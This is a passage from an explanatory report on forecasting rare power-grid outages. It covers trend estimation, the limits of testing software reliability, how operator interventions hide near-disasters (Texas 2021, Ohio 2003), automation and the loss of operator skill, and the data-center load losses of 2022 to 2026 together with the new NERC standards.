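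Estimating a trend in rare events takes far more data than estimating their average rate. The planner's log has six outages that each affected more than a million customers in 30 years. If the rate is constant, one standard error is a factor of about 1.5 either way. If the planner instead allows the rate to change by a fixed percentage each year and estimates it for 30 years after the log ends, one standard error is a factor of almost 9 either way, which is too wide to plan with. Assuming a constant rate gives a narrower range, but if the rate is actually growing by 3 percent a year, the estimate for that same year is too low by a factor of nearly 4.

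Hydrologists have argued about this choice since *Stationarity is dead* (Milly, Betancourt and colleagues, 2008) rejected stationarity as the default for planning water systems. The stakes were large because the world was spending over half a trillion dollars a year on water infrastructure meant to last for decades.

Serinaldi and Kilsby (2015), in *Stationarity is undead*, reworked three published examples from American rivers and added confidence intervals to the estimates. They found that choosing a trend by fitting it to the data adds another source of error, and that the predictions may be no more accurate than those of a stationary model. Using a trend model also means assuming that the trend will continue throughout the life of the dam or flood wall. They would use one only when a well-defined mechanism drives the change. Otherwise they prefer a stationary model with a realistic range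 of error, including an allowance for possible clusters of wet years. *Risks from dismissing stationarity* adds that in longer river and climate records, upward trends often turn downward later.

In *On Critiques of "Stationarity is Dead"* (2015), Milly's group agreed that extra parameters make estimates less certain, and said they had never proposed finding the trend from past data alone. They worried mainly about missing a real trend because the data are noisy. Basic physics implies that a warmer climate changes rainfall and river flow, even where no test can detect the change yet. They also conceded that nobody had found a suitable replacement for stationarity.

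The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest, because both want a physical reason for a trend, not only a line fitted to data. British flood practice is consistent with this. According to *Rapid evidence assessment of non-stationarity in sources of UK flooding*, British engineers routinely assume stationarity for extreme rainfall, river flows, waves and storm surges, but not for average sea level, whose rise has a well-understood cause.

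Milly and colleagues note that past changes such as dams and urban growth are easier to handle than climate change because engineers have seen their effects in other river basins. Climate change has no such precedent, since there is only one globe. AI in infrastructure is between these two cases. A grid operator can learn from another operator that adopted the same software earlier, but it can't learn this way about a failure that would hit every operator at once.

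The planner can learn more about trends from the 600 smaller outages than from the six largest. With all 600, the standard error of a yearly trend is about half a percentage point, so growth of 3 percent a year would be easy to detect. This helps if AI affects outages of every size. If AI affects only the largest, the planner has to look for direct evidence of how it does so, such as how many control rooms run the same model.

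*Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) divides losses from nuclear accidents between 1957 and 2011 into successive groups of 25 events. Safety improved after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, but the paper reports that extreme losses did not become less likely relative to small ones. This supports the view that the shape of the loss distribution's tail stayed the same over time. However, a tail exponent estimated from 25 events has a standard error of a fifth of its value, so the analysis could easily have missed a moderate change.

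### Testing software before it fails

Where operating records are too short, engineers could try to measure a system's failure rate by testing it. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long that would take for the most demanding uses. Aircraft controls, for example, may need a failure probability below one in a billion for a ten-hour flight, which means an average of about 10 billion hours between failures. Engineers would wait an average of more than a million years to see one failure if they tested one copy of the system, and 114 years if they tested 10,000 copies at once.

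A common shortcut is to measure how reliability improves as programmers fix bugs and extrapolate the trend. In one experiment, the failure probability per input fell from 98 percent to 0.08 percent over the first six fixes. By one calculation, the program would reach the aircraft standard after 23 fixes if the trend continued, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years of testing at ten inputs a second.

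Testing brings diminishing returns because the bugs that cause the most failures show up first. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a command and control system. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the average time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

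Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the majority decide. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two or more will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. If the system runs once a second, its chance of failing within an hour is then about one in 100 million. Butler and Finelli show that without independence, that chance could be anything from zero to about 1 percent.

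Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found many more shared failures than there would be if the versions failed independently. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are hard for every version, so when one version fails on an input, the others are more likely to fail on it too. The same problem arises when a company buys AI models from two suppliers and multiplies their failure rates to estimate how often both will fail together.

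Even a very long test can mislead. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in 10 million hours. Engineers who ran the system for a century would have about a 92 percent chance of seeing no joint failure. They might well conclude that the versions fail independently and estimate the risk of a joint failure hundreds of times too low.

These results are about extreme reliability, and most outage planning needs much less. A failure once a century is about one per million hours. A thousand copies running for four months without a failure would provide more than the 300 years of failure-free operation needed to support that limit. But copies running over the same months meet much the same conditions, so their record is good evidence about random faults but not about a rare situation that affects every copy at once. For example, Littlewood and Strigini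 note that American telephone switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990.

Some software is easier to test. If each test takes a tenth of a second and examiners can tell a right answer from a wrong one, 1.3 years of testing could show that a program that makes one decision a day meets the aircraft standard. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, also argues that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

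Computers have become much faster since 1993, so engineers can now simulate far longer tests. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that this helps but think the doubt shifts to whether the simulator is realistic and whether the program that checks the answers is correct. They also deny having set one numerical limit for all software. What engineers can show depends on the system and the evidence they can collect about it.

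### The chance that the model is wrong

Every estimate so far depends on an argument that could contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to include that possibility. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A safety report gives only the probability of a catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Suppose that probability is one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure.

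A one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw is probably optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Experts also make mistakes when the stakes are high. The 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8 because its designers' model left out a reaction involving lithium-7.

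Model error can greatly change a very small probability estimate but has little effect on a moderate one, as the planner's two curves show. The thin-tailed curve puts the chance that an outage affects more than a million customers at 1 in 6 × 10²⁹. If there is a 1 percent chance that this curve is wrong and the power law is right, the probability becomes 1 in 10,000, and almost all of it comes from the power law. The power law itself gives a probability of 1 in 100. A 1 percent chance that the true figure is 1 in 10 would raise that estimate only to 1.09 in 100.

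Ord and colleagues argue that a flawed argument for a near-zero risk is more likely to have understated the risk than overstated it, because almost any other value is higher. They agree that no argument is ever certain, but point out that a second, independent argument reduces the doubt. If the planner's outage statistics and an engineering simulation each have a 10 percent chance of being badly wrong, and their errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 1 percent. The 1 percent figure would not hold if both assumed that two AI suppliers never fail together.

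## Human intervention hidden in the outage record

An outage record shows what happened after people tried to limit the damage. If grid operators cut off one city to save a region, the log records the city's outage but not the regional one they prevented. This loss of the largest events from a record is called hidden truncation. It is a problem when extrapolating from old records because automation may change how often and how well people intervene.

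### How truncation distorts the numbers

Suppose that disturbances capable of becoming disasters arise u times a year, and operators stop a share h of them. The recorded rate of disasters is then

r = (1 − h) × u

If h, the share of potential disasters that operators prevent, falls from 95 to 80 percent, the share that gets through rises from 5 to 20 percent. Recorded disasters quadruple, even with the same weather, equipment and demand for power. The same 15-point fall from 50 to 35 percent would raise them by only 30 percent. Planners therefore have more reason to worry about a decline in operators' performance where operators have been more successful.

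The regional planner's log has six outages that each cut off more than a million customers. Perhaps 120 disturbances would have grown that large without intervention, and operators stopped 95 percent of them. Or perhaps there were only twelve, and operators stopped half. Both histories produce the same log, but if h drops by fifteen percentage points, the next thirty years would bring 24 such outages in the first case and about eight in the second. A longer log would give a better estimate of r, but because r depends only on the product of u and 1 − h, it wouldn't help the planner choose between the two histories.

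The same problem affects upper limits calculated from a record with no failures. Twenty years without a failure gave an upper limit of about 0.15 failures a year, but that limit applies to the grid together with its operators. If the operators had been stopping 95 percent of potential failures and now stop 80 percent, the limit rises to 0.6 a year.

Truncation can also change the shape of the tail. Suppose the underlying tail exponent is 1, and operators stop half of the disturbances that would reach 100,000 customers and 95 percent of those that would reach a million. If the share that gets through keeps falling tenfold with each tenfold increase in size, the recorded exponent is 2. A planner relying on that record would expect far fewer huge outages than the grid could produce without its operators.

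### Data that could help

To estimate h, someone has to count the disturbances that operators stopped. NERC tracks how long operators shed load, which means deliberately cutting off customers to protect the grid. Utility Dive (2021) reported a total of 22.4 hours in 2020, a significant increase over recent years. NERC also collects the grid frequency data behind *Review of the Recent Frequency Performance*, which covers all three American interconnections. Similar data could show how often frequency came close to a dangerous limit, and control-room logs could show who acted and when. In a simulator, researchers can give many crews the same emergency and also run it with nobody responding. However, crews in a simulator expect trouble and may be more alert than usual.

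Even good logs would leave a wide margin of error. If they showed that operators stopped 38 of 40 near-disasters, the best estimate of h would be 95 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval for the share that gets through would run from 0.6 to 17 percent.

Deciding which disturbances to count is even harder. If half of those 38 would have died out by themselves, operators stopped 19 out of 21, and the share that got through was almost twice as high as when all 38 are counted. The same doubt applies to newer incidents in which people stepped in, such as when operators at the American grid company PJM responded in July 2026 and when Amazon's cloud business, AWS, needed manual recovery in October 2025.

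### Texas, 15 February 2021

The best-documented near-disaster of this kind happened during a winter storm in Texas. *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages* (2021), by NERC and the federal energy regulator, FERC, reconstructs it minute by minute. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which operates the state's main grid, can import only 1,220 MW from neighboring grids, so it has to resolve most shortages on its own.

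American grids run at a frequency of 60 hertz (Hz). The frequency falls when demand exceeds generation, and generators disconnect to protect themselves if it stays too low for too long. Around 10 p.m. on 14 February, freezing power plants began to fail faster, and ERCOT lost about 6,000 MW of capacity over three hours. It first called on customers who had agreed to reduce their use in an emergency, and at 1:20 a.m. it began ordering utilities to cut off other customers.

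| Time | Frequency | Total cuts ordered |
|---|---|---|
| 1:20 a.m. | 59.944 Hz | 1,000 MW |
| 1:45 a.m. | 59.820 Hz | 2,000 MW |
| 1:50 a.m. | 59.496 Hz | 5,000 MW |
| 1:54 a.m. | 59.304 Hz (lowest) | 5,000 MW |
| 1:55 a.m. | 59.306 Hz | 8,500 MW |
| 2:02 a.m. | Above 60 Hz | 10,500 MW |

The first cut brought frequency back to 60 Hz by 1:26. Then more plants failed, with 1,712 MW lost within five minutes. At 1:51 frequency fell below 59.4 Hz, which started a nine-minute timer on many of the remaining generators. It stayed below that level for 4 minutes and 23 seconds. If it had stayed there for another 4 minutes and 37 seconds, about 17,000 MW of generation would have disconnected, potentially blacking out the entire Texas grid.

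At the lowest point the grid was still supplying about 61,600 MW. The cuts peaked at 20,000 MW that evening, so a total collapse would have been about three times as large as the actual event. If cost rises with the 1.5 power of size, it would have cost more than five times as much. The largest blackout in the North American record, in August 2003, was about the same size as such a collapse, at 61,800 MW according to *August 14, 2003 Blackout in the United States and Canada* (2004).

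Even the smaller event is hard to find in the raw data. Utilities report disturbances to the government on Form OE-417, and Secure the Grid's *TRE Region OE 417 Data for February 2021* (2021) reproduces the Texas entries. The cuts that began that night were the largest controlled power cut in American history, but their entry lists both the megawatts and the number of customers as "Unknown", so analysts who relied on it could not tell how large they were.

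It is less certain than the timer suggests that operators prevented a total blackout, because Texas also had automatic protection. At 59.3 Hz, relays would have automatically cut off 5 percent of demand. Frequency came within 0.004 Hz of that level, and relays did cut off about 276 MW. If the operators had done slightly less, the 5 percent cut might have saved the grid.

FERC and NERC warn that sudden automatic cuts on top of the manual ones could have made things worse by raising voltage or frequency too far and disconnecting more generators. They conclude that only a detailed simulation could show how far the blackout would have spread. The protection also had a gap between 59.3 and 59.4 Hz, where the timer on the generators was running but frequency was still too high to set off the automatic cuts. If the timer had run out, the grid would have lost about 28 percent of its generation, while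 ERCOT's rules reserved at least 25 percent of demand for automatic cuts. Those figures are close enough to leave the outcome in doubt. Texas should probably count as a fraction of a prevented disaster in an estimate of h.

The operators' later cuts also weakened the automatic protection. As the day went on, utilities ran short of neighborhoods to disconnect in rotation and used some of the circuits reserved for the relays. Those circuits could no longer help in a sudden collapse. NERC's *Managing UFLS Obligations Service Critical Loads during Energy Emergency* (2022) explains that automatic cuts back up manual ones in case those are insufficient, but that reserving circuits for them leaves operators fewer to disconnect manually.

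### August 2003

In August 2003, operators in an Ohio control room had far more time than those in Texas but did not use it. The alarm software at FirstEnergy, a utility serving the Cleveland and Akron area, stopped working shortly after 2:14 p.m. The operators did not begin to suspect a fault until more than 90 minutes later, according to NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004).

The grid was still safe well after the alarms failed. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* reports that investigators simulated conditions at 3:05 p.m. and tested more than 800 possible failures, none of which would have pushed a line or a voltage beyond its limit. Then FirstEnergy lost a major line, and others followed over the next hour. Without alarms, the operators did nothing about falling voltages and dismissed a call from a neighboring utility about a line that had disconnected.

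Alison Silverstein, one of the investigators, said disconnecting 1,500 MW in northern Ohio would have kept the blackout "a local Ohio problem" (Los Angeles Times, *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*). The actual blackout was about 41 times that size and affected an estimated 50 million people. It began to spread across the region at 4:06 p.m. and crossed much of the northeastern United States and Canada in seven minutes (Los Angeles Times, *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*).

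The record therefore includes the 2003 blackout at full size but the Texas event at only about a third of its possible size. Working instruments probably account for much of the difference, but not all of it. A power shortage shows up in the frequency of the whole grid, whereas the trouble in Ohio was local and harder to see. FirstEnergy was also badly prepared. The task force found no plan for the unexpected loss of the Perry nuclear plant, the most important plant for voltage in the area.

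Both grids had also received earlier warnings. In the summer of 2002, a transformer connected to FirstEnergy's network was severely overloaded for eleven days. American Electric Power, which owned the transformer, then simulated failures around it and found nine pairs of failures that would probably lead to a voltage collapse across northeast Ohio. It shared the results with FirstEnergy in May 2003, but neither company could identify a change to make that summer. Texas had to cut off customers during a cold spell in 2011. Ten years later, 26 generating units on its grid still had no plan for winter weather, despite repeated recommendations. A planner could have learned more about the coming disasters from these near misses than from the outage log.

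### Operators in simulated cascades

Simulations can show what happens with and without human intervention, which a historical record can't. Blackouts typically develop slowly at first, then quickly. Panteli, Crossley and Kirschen, in *Reliability analysis of defense plans against slow and fast cascading phenomena*, look at ineffective responses by operators in the early stages, when people still have time to act. In a simulated version of the western American grid, *A study of cascading failures in real and synthetic power grid topologies* (2016) found an early period in every large blackout when few lines failed, the damage stayed in one area, and the grid delivered almost as much power as before. Operators have an opportunity to intervene during this period, but the limited damage also makes the danger easy to overlook.

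Kamyab (2024) separates failures to diagnose the problem from failures to carry out the remedy. The operators in Ohio failed to diagnose the problem. In Texas the problem was easy to diagnose, but it was difficult to cut demand quickly enough. *Stochastic Model for Power Grid Dynamics* allows the simulated operator to do nothing, respond imperfectly or respond optimally. Running the same disturbances with no response and with a realistic one would give a value for h, at least for the simulated grid.

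Wang, Rahnamay-Naeini and colleagues, in *Impacts of Operators' Behavior on Reliability of Power Grids during Cascading Failures*, went further and calculated how human error changes the outage tail. They used a standard test grid with 186 lines. After each line failure, the simulated cascade either stops or goes on to another line, and the chance that it stops is

P(stop) × (1 − b × HEP)

P(stop) is the chance that the cascade stops at each step with perfect operators, HEP is the probability of a human error, and b sets how much an error matters. The error probability comes from a method developed for nuclear plants, which multiplies a baseline to account for stress and lack of time. The baseline for a diagnosis is 1 percent. Extreme stress multiplies it by 5, and having only the minimum time needed multiplies it by 10, so together they raise it to 50 percent. With the value of b that Wang's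 team chose for a fast-growing cascade, a 50 percent error probability would cut the chance of stopping at each step by three quarters.

When demand was 75 percent of generating capacity, perfect operators kept the tail thin, but adding human error turned it into a power law. At 90 percent, the tail was a power law even with perfect operators. In a third setting, where operators could disconnect nearly all demand and lines stayed in service closer to their full capacity, the tail remained thin despite human error.

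So in this model operators' skill can determine the shape of the tail, but only on a grid that is neither very safe nor very strained. That conflicts with the theory of Nesti's team, in which city sizes alone set the exponent. The model is weaker evidence about real grids, because the values of b are assumptions and it measures blackouts by failed lines instead of megawatts or customers. Planners can use it mainly as a warning that a change in operators' performance could affect the shape of the tail as well as the number of blackouts.

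Training could improve operators' performance. *Correlating Grid-operators' Performance with Cascading Failures in Smart-Grids* (2019) models the probability of operator error as depending on operators' training and experience as well as the state of the grid. A planner could use a model like this to ask what happens if operators get less practice.

### Whether automation erodes skill

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": the more an automated system does, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are when it fails. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that the same applies to AI agents, and that people who start out with them may never learn the skills they need to take over.

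The most discussed field evidence comes from medicine. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reviews a study of doctors who used AI to find growths during colonoscopies. After AI became routine, the doctors found a growth in 22.4 percent of the procedures they did without it, down from 28.4 percent. But the study covered only nineteen doctors, and the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection. The number of growths found per procedure also did not fall significantly, which is hard to explain if the doctors had lost skill.

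The evidence from aviation is older and more established. According to the same review, automation left pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakened their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose a failure and decide what to do next. The finding about manual skills is disputed, and *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) cites a study of airline pilots that reports their fine-motor flying skills eroded. Losing diagnostic skill would be the greater worry for grid operators, because diagnosis failed in 2003.

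None of this measures how well grid operators perform after years with AI, but even a moderate decline could let many more disasters through. If operators who had stopped 95 percent of disasters lost a fifth of their success, about as much as the doctors' detection rate fell, they would stop 76 percent, and nearly five times as many disasters would get through.

Companies can maintain people's skills by keeping them in practice. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) points out that this costs money, because output falls while people learn by doing work that AI does better. A company that sees no disasters in its log may find that cost hard to justify, even if its skilled operators are the reason there were none.

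### The case for automation

There are good reasons to think automation will prevent more disasters than it causes, the most obvious being its speed. Nobody in a control room could have diagnosed the Iberian collapse and ordered cuts in less than half a minute. In a failure that fast, h is close to zero for people, so a planner would lose almost nothing by handing the task to machines. In Texas, many large customers had equipment that disconnects automatically at 59.7 Hz, well above the frequency at which generators' timers start.

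Automatic protection can act quickly and still fail, as the automatic cuts in Spain and Portugal did. But designers can extend it to a new kind of collapse once they know about it, whereas people can't be trained to react within a second.

People also cause outages or fail to prevent them. On the day of the 2003 blackout, someone fixed a monitoring tool and then forgot to switch it back on. The 2011 blackout in the American Southwest cut power to about 7 million people. It developed over 11 minutes, during which the regional coordinator issued no instructions. Operators could have prevented it by acting earlier on warnings from their own software, according to the Electricity Forum's *FERC-NERC blackout report calls for improved planning*.

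A fair comparison has to include the disasters that people cause. If they cause c disasters a year, the recorded rate is

r = (1 − h) × u + c

Suppose one potential disaster arises each year and operators stop 95 percent of them, but human mistakes cause another disaster every twenty years. The record would then show an average of one disaster a decade. An automated system that stopped only 90 percent, and caused none itself, would have the same average. It could therefore be noticeably worse than people at handling emergencies without increasing the total number of disasters. In practice software causes failures too, so the system would have to stop more than 90 percent to match the human record.

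### When automation changes the truncation

Disasters that people used to stop, and that were therefore missing from the outage record, start to appear in it when automation takes over from those people and does the job less well, or leaves them too out of practice to step in. The risk is greatest for slow, unfamiliar failures, where people had time to work out what was wrong.

Automation strengthens the truncation when it stops failures that were too fast for people to stop, or when it warns people earlier and more clearly. Customers are better off because fewer disasters happen. But the planner's log becomes a poorer guide to what would happen if the automation failed, since it contains even fewer examples of what the grid could do without protection.

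The same system can do both, one after the other. Suppose that 20 potential disasters arise each decade, 18 of a familiar kind and two unfamiliar, and that operators stop 95 percent of each kind, so one disaster a decade gets through. A company then installs automation that stops 99.5 percent of the familiar ones and leaves the unfamiliar ones to its operators. While the operators keep their skills, the rate falls to about one disaster every 50 years. If lack of practice later reduces the share of unfamiliar ones they can expect to stop from 95 to roughly 50 percent, the rate returns to about one a decade, and more than nine in ten of those disasters are unfamiliar.

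A planner who extrapolated from the good years would underestimate the later rate by a factor of almost six. Regular drills with the automation switched off could reveal the decline in skill before it led to outages.

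## Data centers dropping off the grid, 2022 to 2026

Grid planners have long prepared for a power plant to fail suddenly, but they did not plan for a large block of demand to disappear, which happens when many data centers switch to their own backup power at once. Supply then exceeds demand, so frequency rises across the grid, and voltage rises nearby because less power flows through the lines. NERC has compared the effect to a large nuclear plant starting up instantly and without warning, according to Bloomberg's *Data Centers Pose Threat to Electric Grids, US Regulator Says* (2025).

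These events are a useful test of the historical record because planners had not allowed for this kind of failure, it grew much larger within a few years, and engineers measured its growth. The data centers kept running on batteries and generators, so a planner's outage log would probably contain none of these events.

### The events so far

The best-documented losses come from Ireland and Northern Virginia. Brandon Owens, founder of the energy-data platform AIxEnergy, gives the Irish figures in an opinion piece and credits them to the grid operators EirGrid and SONI. The Virginia figures come from PJM, whose grid includes the utility Dominion's service area. For February 2025, NERC's chief engineer gave a higher figure than PJM.

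| Date | Place | Demand lost |
|---|---|---|
| 7 January 2022 | Ireland | 74 MW |
| 13 December 2022 | Ireland | 204 MW |
| 10 July 2024 | Northern Virginia | About 1,500 MW |
| 26 January 2025 | Ireland | 321 MW |
| 17 February 2025 | Northern Virginia | About 1,500 MW (PJM) or 1,800 MW (NERC's engineer) |
| 8 May 2025 | Ireland | 387 MW |
| 22 July 2026 | Northern Virginia | About 3,800 MW |

The Irish losses grew fivefold in 40 months, and each of the four was larger than the one before. If every order were equally likely, the chance of this would be 1 in 24. This is some evidence of a trend, although the list includes only major events. The Virginia series is too short for the same argument, because the last of three events would be the largest a third of the time even without a trend.

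Smaller losses are common. *Best Practices for Large Load Interconnections* (Zahedi, Zamani and Anilkumar, 2025) mentions 25 cases between late 2023 and early 2025 in which cryptocurrency mines dropped 100 to 400 MW each. NERC counted two data-center losses above 1,000 MW in 2025 and many more above 100 MW, according to POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*.

Other industries had caused similar losses of demand earlier. Between November 2020 and March 2023, faults near a large industrial site on the Texas coast caused eight losses of roughly 400 to 700 MW each. In December 2022, West Texas lost about 1,560 MW of demand, including about 420 MW at oil and gas facilities. Owens reports that a circuit breaker failed there, so the fault lasted 19 cycles, or about a third of a second. In Virginia, much shorter faults had a similar effect even though every breaker worked.

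### The mechanism in July 2024

NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* describes the first Virginia event. At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line and caused a short circuit. The breakers at both ends of the line opened within a few hundredths of a second. They then closed automatically, because many faults clear by themselves, but this fault was permanent, so they opened again.

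Equipment at each end of the line made three attempts to reconnect it. The first attempts at the two ends happened together and the other four separately, so with the original fault, the area had six faults in 82 seconds. During each fault, voltage nearby fell to between 25 and 40 percent of normal. No dip lasted longer than 66 milliseconds, and all six together lasted about a third of a second.

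The utility disconnected none of the 1,500 MW. The data centers' own equipment did, in one of three ways:

- **Battery systems.** An uninterruptible power supply (UPS) switches the computers to batteries when voltage dips and normally switches them back as soon as voltage recovers. The grid sees only a brief loss.
- **Rotary systems.** A spinning flywheel supplies power while a diesel engine starts. Someone usually has to switch the load back to the grid by hand.
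- **Dip counters.** A controller counts the dips and moves the whole load to backup power after a set number, typically three within a minute. The load stays there until someone reconnects it manually.

The third dip came 16 seconds after the first. About 1,260 MW then dropped off the grid and stayed off for hours. NERC attributes most of the loss to the interaction between the dip counters and the line's repeated attempts to reconnect. Both worked as intended, but nobody had coordinated them.

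This is a common-mode failure. Voltage dips spread across a region almost instantly, so equipment with the same settings responds at the same time at dozens of sites. Shalin Savalia, an electrical engineer at Amazon Web Services, writes in POWER Magazine that data-center companies copied reference designs from campus to campus. They chose cautious settings because switching to batteries costs almost nothing, while losing power to the computers is very expensive. That made sense for each building when the industry was too small to affect the grid.

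The NERC review partly supports him. It found many variations in equipment and controls, but 84 percent of the demand loss still occurred at the third dip. The backup systems protected each building well, but their shared response created a new problem for the grid.

The sites also seem to be getting larger. About 70 data centers disconnected in July 2024 and about 40 in February 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report that alchristie reproduced in *The Tail Wagging the Dog*. Even with PJM's lower figure for February, the average loss per site rose from about 21 MW to 38 MW.

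### Two drops in July 2026

The third Virginia event began at 7:56 a.m. on 22 July 2026, when a conductor pulled loose from its fitting on another 230-kilovolt line. The apparent cause was overheating from badly tightened bolts. Wharton (2026), in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, gives a timeline from Dominion's preliminary findings:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:56:09 | The line disconnects, reconnects at once and disconnects again |
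| 7:56:25 and 7:56:30 | Each end tries again and fails |
| 7:56:33 | 2,970 MW of demand drops |
| 7:57:25 and 7:57:30 | Each end makes its last attempt |
| 7:57:40 | Another 1,099 MW drops |

There were again six faults in just over 80 seconds. Four of them came before the first drop, so dip counters may have been responsible again. However, the preliminary findings attribute the event only to the data centers' general lack of *ride-through*, the ability of equipment to stay connected to the grid during a brief voltage disturbance.

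According to PJM, the first drop in demand raised the voltage in Virginia, and the high voltage disconnected a second group of data centers. Capacitor banks that had been supporting the voltage switched off automatically, and operators took further action to lower it. If PJM's account is right, this was coupling as well as common-mode failure. The Iberian blackout grew through a similar feedback among generators.

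The second drop also came ten seconds after the line's last failed attempt to reconnect, so another voltage dip may have contributed. If high voltage caused the second drop, keeping the first group connected would probably have prevented both drops. But if the repeated dips caused it, the second group would need different settings too.

The two drops add up to 4,069 MW, but PJM's total demand fell by 3,779 MW, from 99,984 to 96,205 MW. Some of the first group may have reconnected before the second disconnected. The loss was under 4 percent of PJM's demand but about 22 percent of the demand in Dominion's area.

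### What a planner could have predicted

Before July 2024, the largest data-center loss in the Irish series was 204 MW. The first Virginia event, that month, was more than seven times as large. A planner would have found no precedent for a loss that large among data centers, but oil fields in Texas had already had one of about the same size.

Suppose instead that the planner started after the first Virginia event, when the largest known loss was 1,500 MW. A planner who treated that figure as the maximum would have been unprepared for a loss 2.5 times as large two years later.

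Adjusting the 1,500 MW loss for growth in data center demand would have given a better estimate of the later loss, but still one that was too low. Zahedi and colleagues report that American data centers used 58 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2014 and 176 in 2023, and that the Department of Energy projected 325 to 580 for 2028, which implies growth of 13 to 27 percent a year. Increasing the 1,500 MW loss at those rates for two years gives 1,900 to 2,400 MW. Virginia's data centers may have grown faster than the national average, but peak demand in Dominion's whole area rose only about 9 percent between the summers of 2024 and 2026. The rest of the increase in lost load probably came from the fault's location and the number of sites it affected.

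A heavy-tailed curve would have made the 2026 event much less surprising. Under a power law with exponent 1, a loss that exceeds 1,500 MW has about a 40 percent chance of exceeding 3,800 MW. But the planner would have had to take that exponent from blackouts, with little reason to think data centers follow the same curve.

The best method would have been to add up the demand that one fault could disconnect. Dominion's two data-center clusters in Northern Virginia have peaked at 4,248 and 2,186 MW. If every site in both clusters disconnected at those peaks, the grid would lose about 6,400 MW of demand, or 1.7 times the 2026 loss. The clusters may have peaked at different times, so their combined maximum could be somewhat lower, but the area also has data centers outside these clusters.

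This gives a rough upper limit on the size of the initial loss, which the event record alone could not provide. It doesn't give a probability or cover further losses that might follow if generators or other customers also disconnected. The limit will rise as companies build more data centers. According to POWER Magazine, PJM expects its peak demand to grow by about 32,000 MW between 2024 and 2030, roughly 30,000 MW of it from data centers.

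Engineers did anticipate larger losses. In its review of the 2024 event, published in January 2025, NERC advised grid companies to study how much demand a fault could disconnect. About four months before the 2026 event, PJM's head of operations, Mike Bryson, asked in the Wall Street Journal report what would happen if 3,000 or 5,000 MW disconnected. NERC and Bryson based these warnings on a known mechanism and growing demand, with only two Virginia events as precedents.

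### How well the grid coped

The grid absorbed all three losses. PJM reported no significant effect on reliability in July 2026. Its operators reduced generation and brought the imbalance back within its limit in nine of the 30 minutes the rules allow. The data centers returned to the grid within half an hour, compared with hours in 2024.

Frequency rose to 60.092 Hz in 2026, compared with 60.047 Hz in 2024. The 2026 loss was 2.5 times as large as the 2024 loss, and the rise in frequency was about twice as large. Both peaks were far below 61.2 Hz, the highest frequency at which PJM's draft rules would require data centers to keep running indefinitely. On this evidence, the Eastern Interconnection could probably absorb a considerably larger loss without a dangerous rise in frequency.

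Losing the same amount of load raises frequency more on a smaller grid. In Texas, the losses of 400 to 700 MW near the coast raised frequency as high as 60.11 Hz, more than the 3,800 MW loss did in the East. The Eastern grid's size gives less protection against voltage problems than against frequency problems, because voltage is more local. Mark Henry notes in *Large Load Risk* that conditions in July 2026 took longer than usual to return to normal because the change in power flow was so large.

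Timing probably also helped. Total demand was near 100,000 MW that morning, so many power plants were likely running with room to reduce their output. Savalia points out that plants already at their minimum cannot go lower. The same loss on a mild night, when demand is low, could be harder to handle. Three successful recoveries are too few to show how the grid would cope in less favorable conditions.

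### New rules

NERC's response supports the view that engineers learn from failures before they become disasters. It set up a task force on large loads in August 2024 and issued a first alert in September 2025, according to POWER Magazine's *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*. In May 2026 it issued a Level 3 alert with "essential actions" on modeling, monitoring and protection. The alert also tells companies that expect to serve a data center within two years to act before the first connection request arrives (NERC, 2026). However, the alert is not an enforceable standard.

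Texas regulators approved a ride-through rule on 9 July 2026, and it took effect on 1 August. Egan and Choi (2026) explain in *PJM LCL Ride-through Requirements* that the Texas rule exempts some older sites, including those operating by 14 November 2025. The part covering dips to between 50 and 80 percent of normal voltage does not fully apply until after 1 January 2028. Even so, a NERC working group has proposed the rule as a baseline for the whole continent.

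On 16 July 2026, six days before the largest event, FERC ordered NERC to file mandatory standards by 31 December. FERC's order, *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026), also requires a plan for further standards by 1 March 2027. The first standards cover connection studies, modeling data, communications, coordination of protection equipment and monitoring of disturbances, according to a draft list from NERC (2026). They would apply to sites of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kV or more (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*).

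NERC has moved ahead of the deadline. The standards passed their final ballot by mid-October (Patel, 2026, *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot*). NERC and PJM submitted separate proposals to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). FERC must still approve the standards before they become binding.

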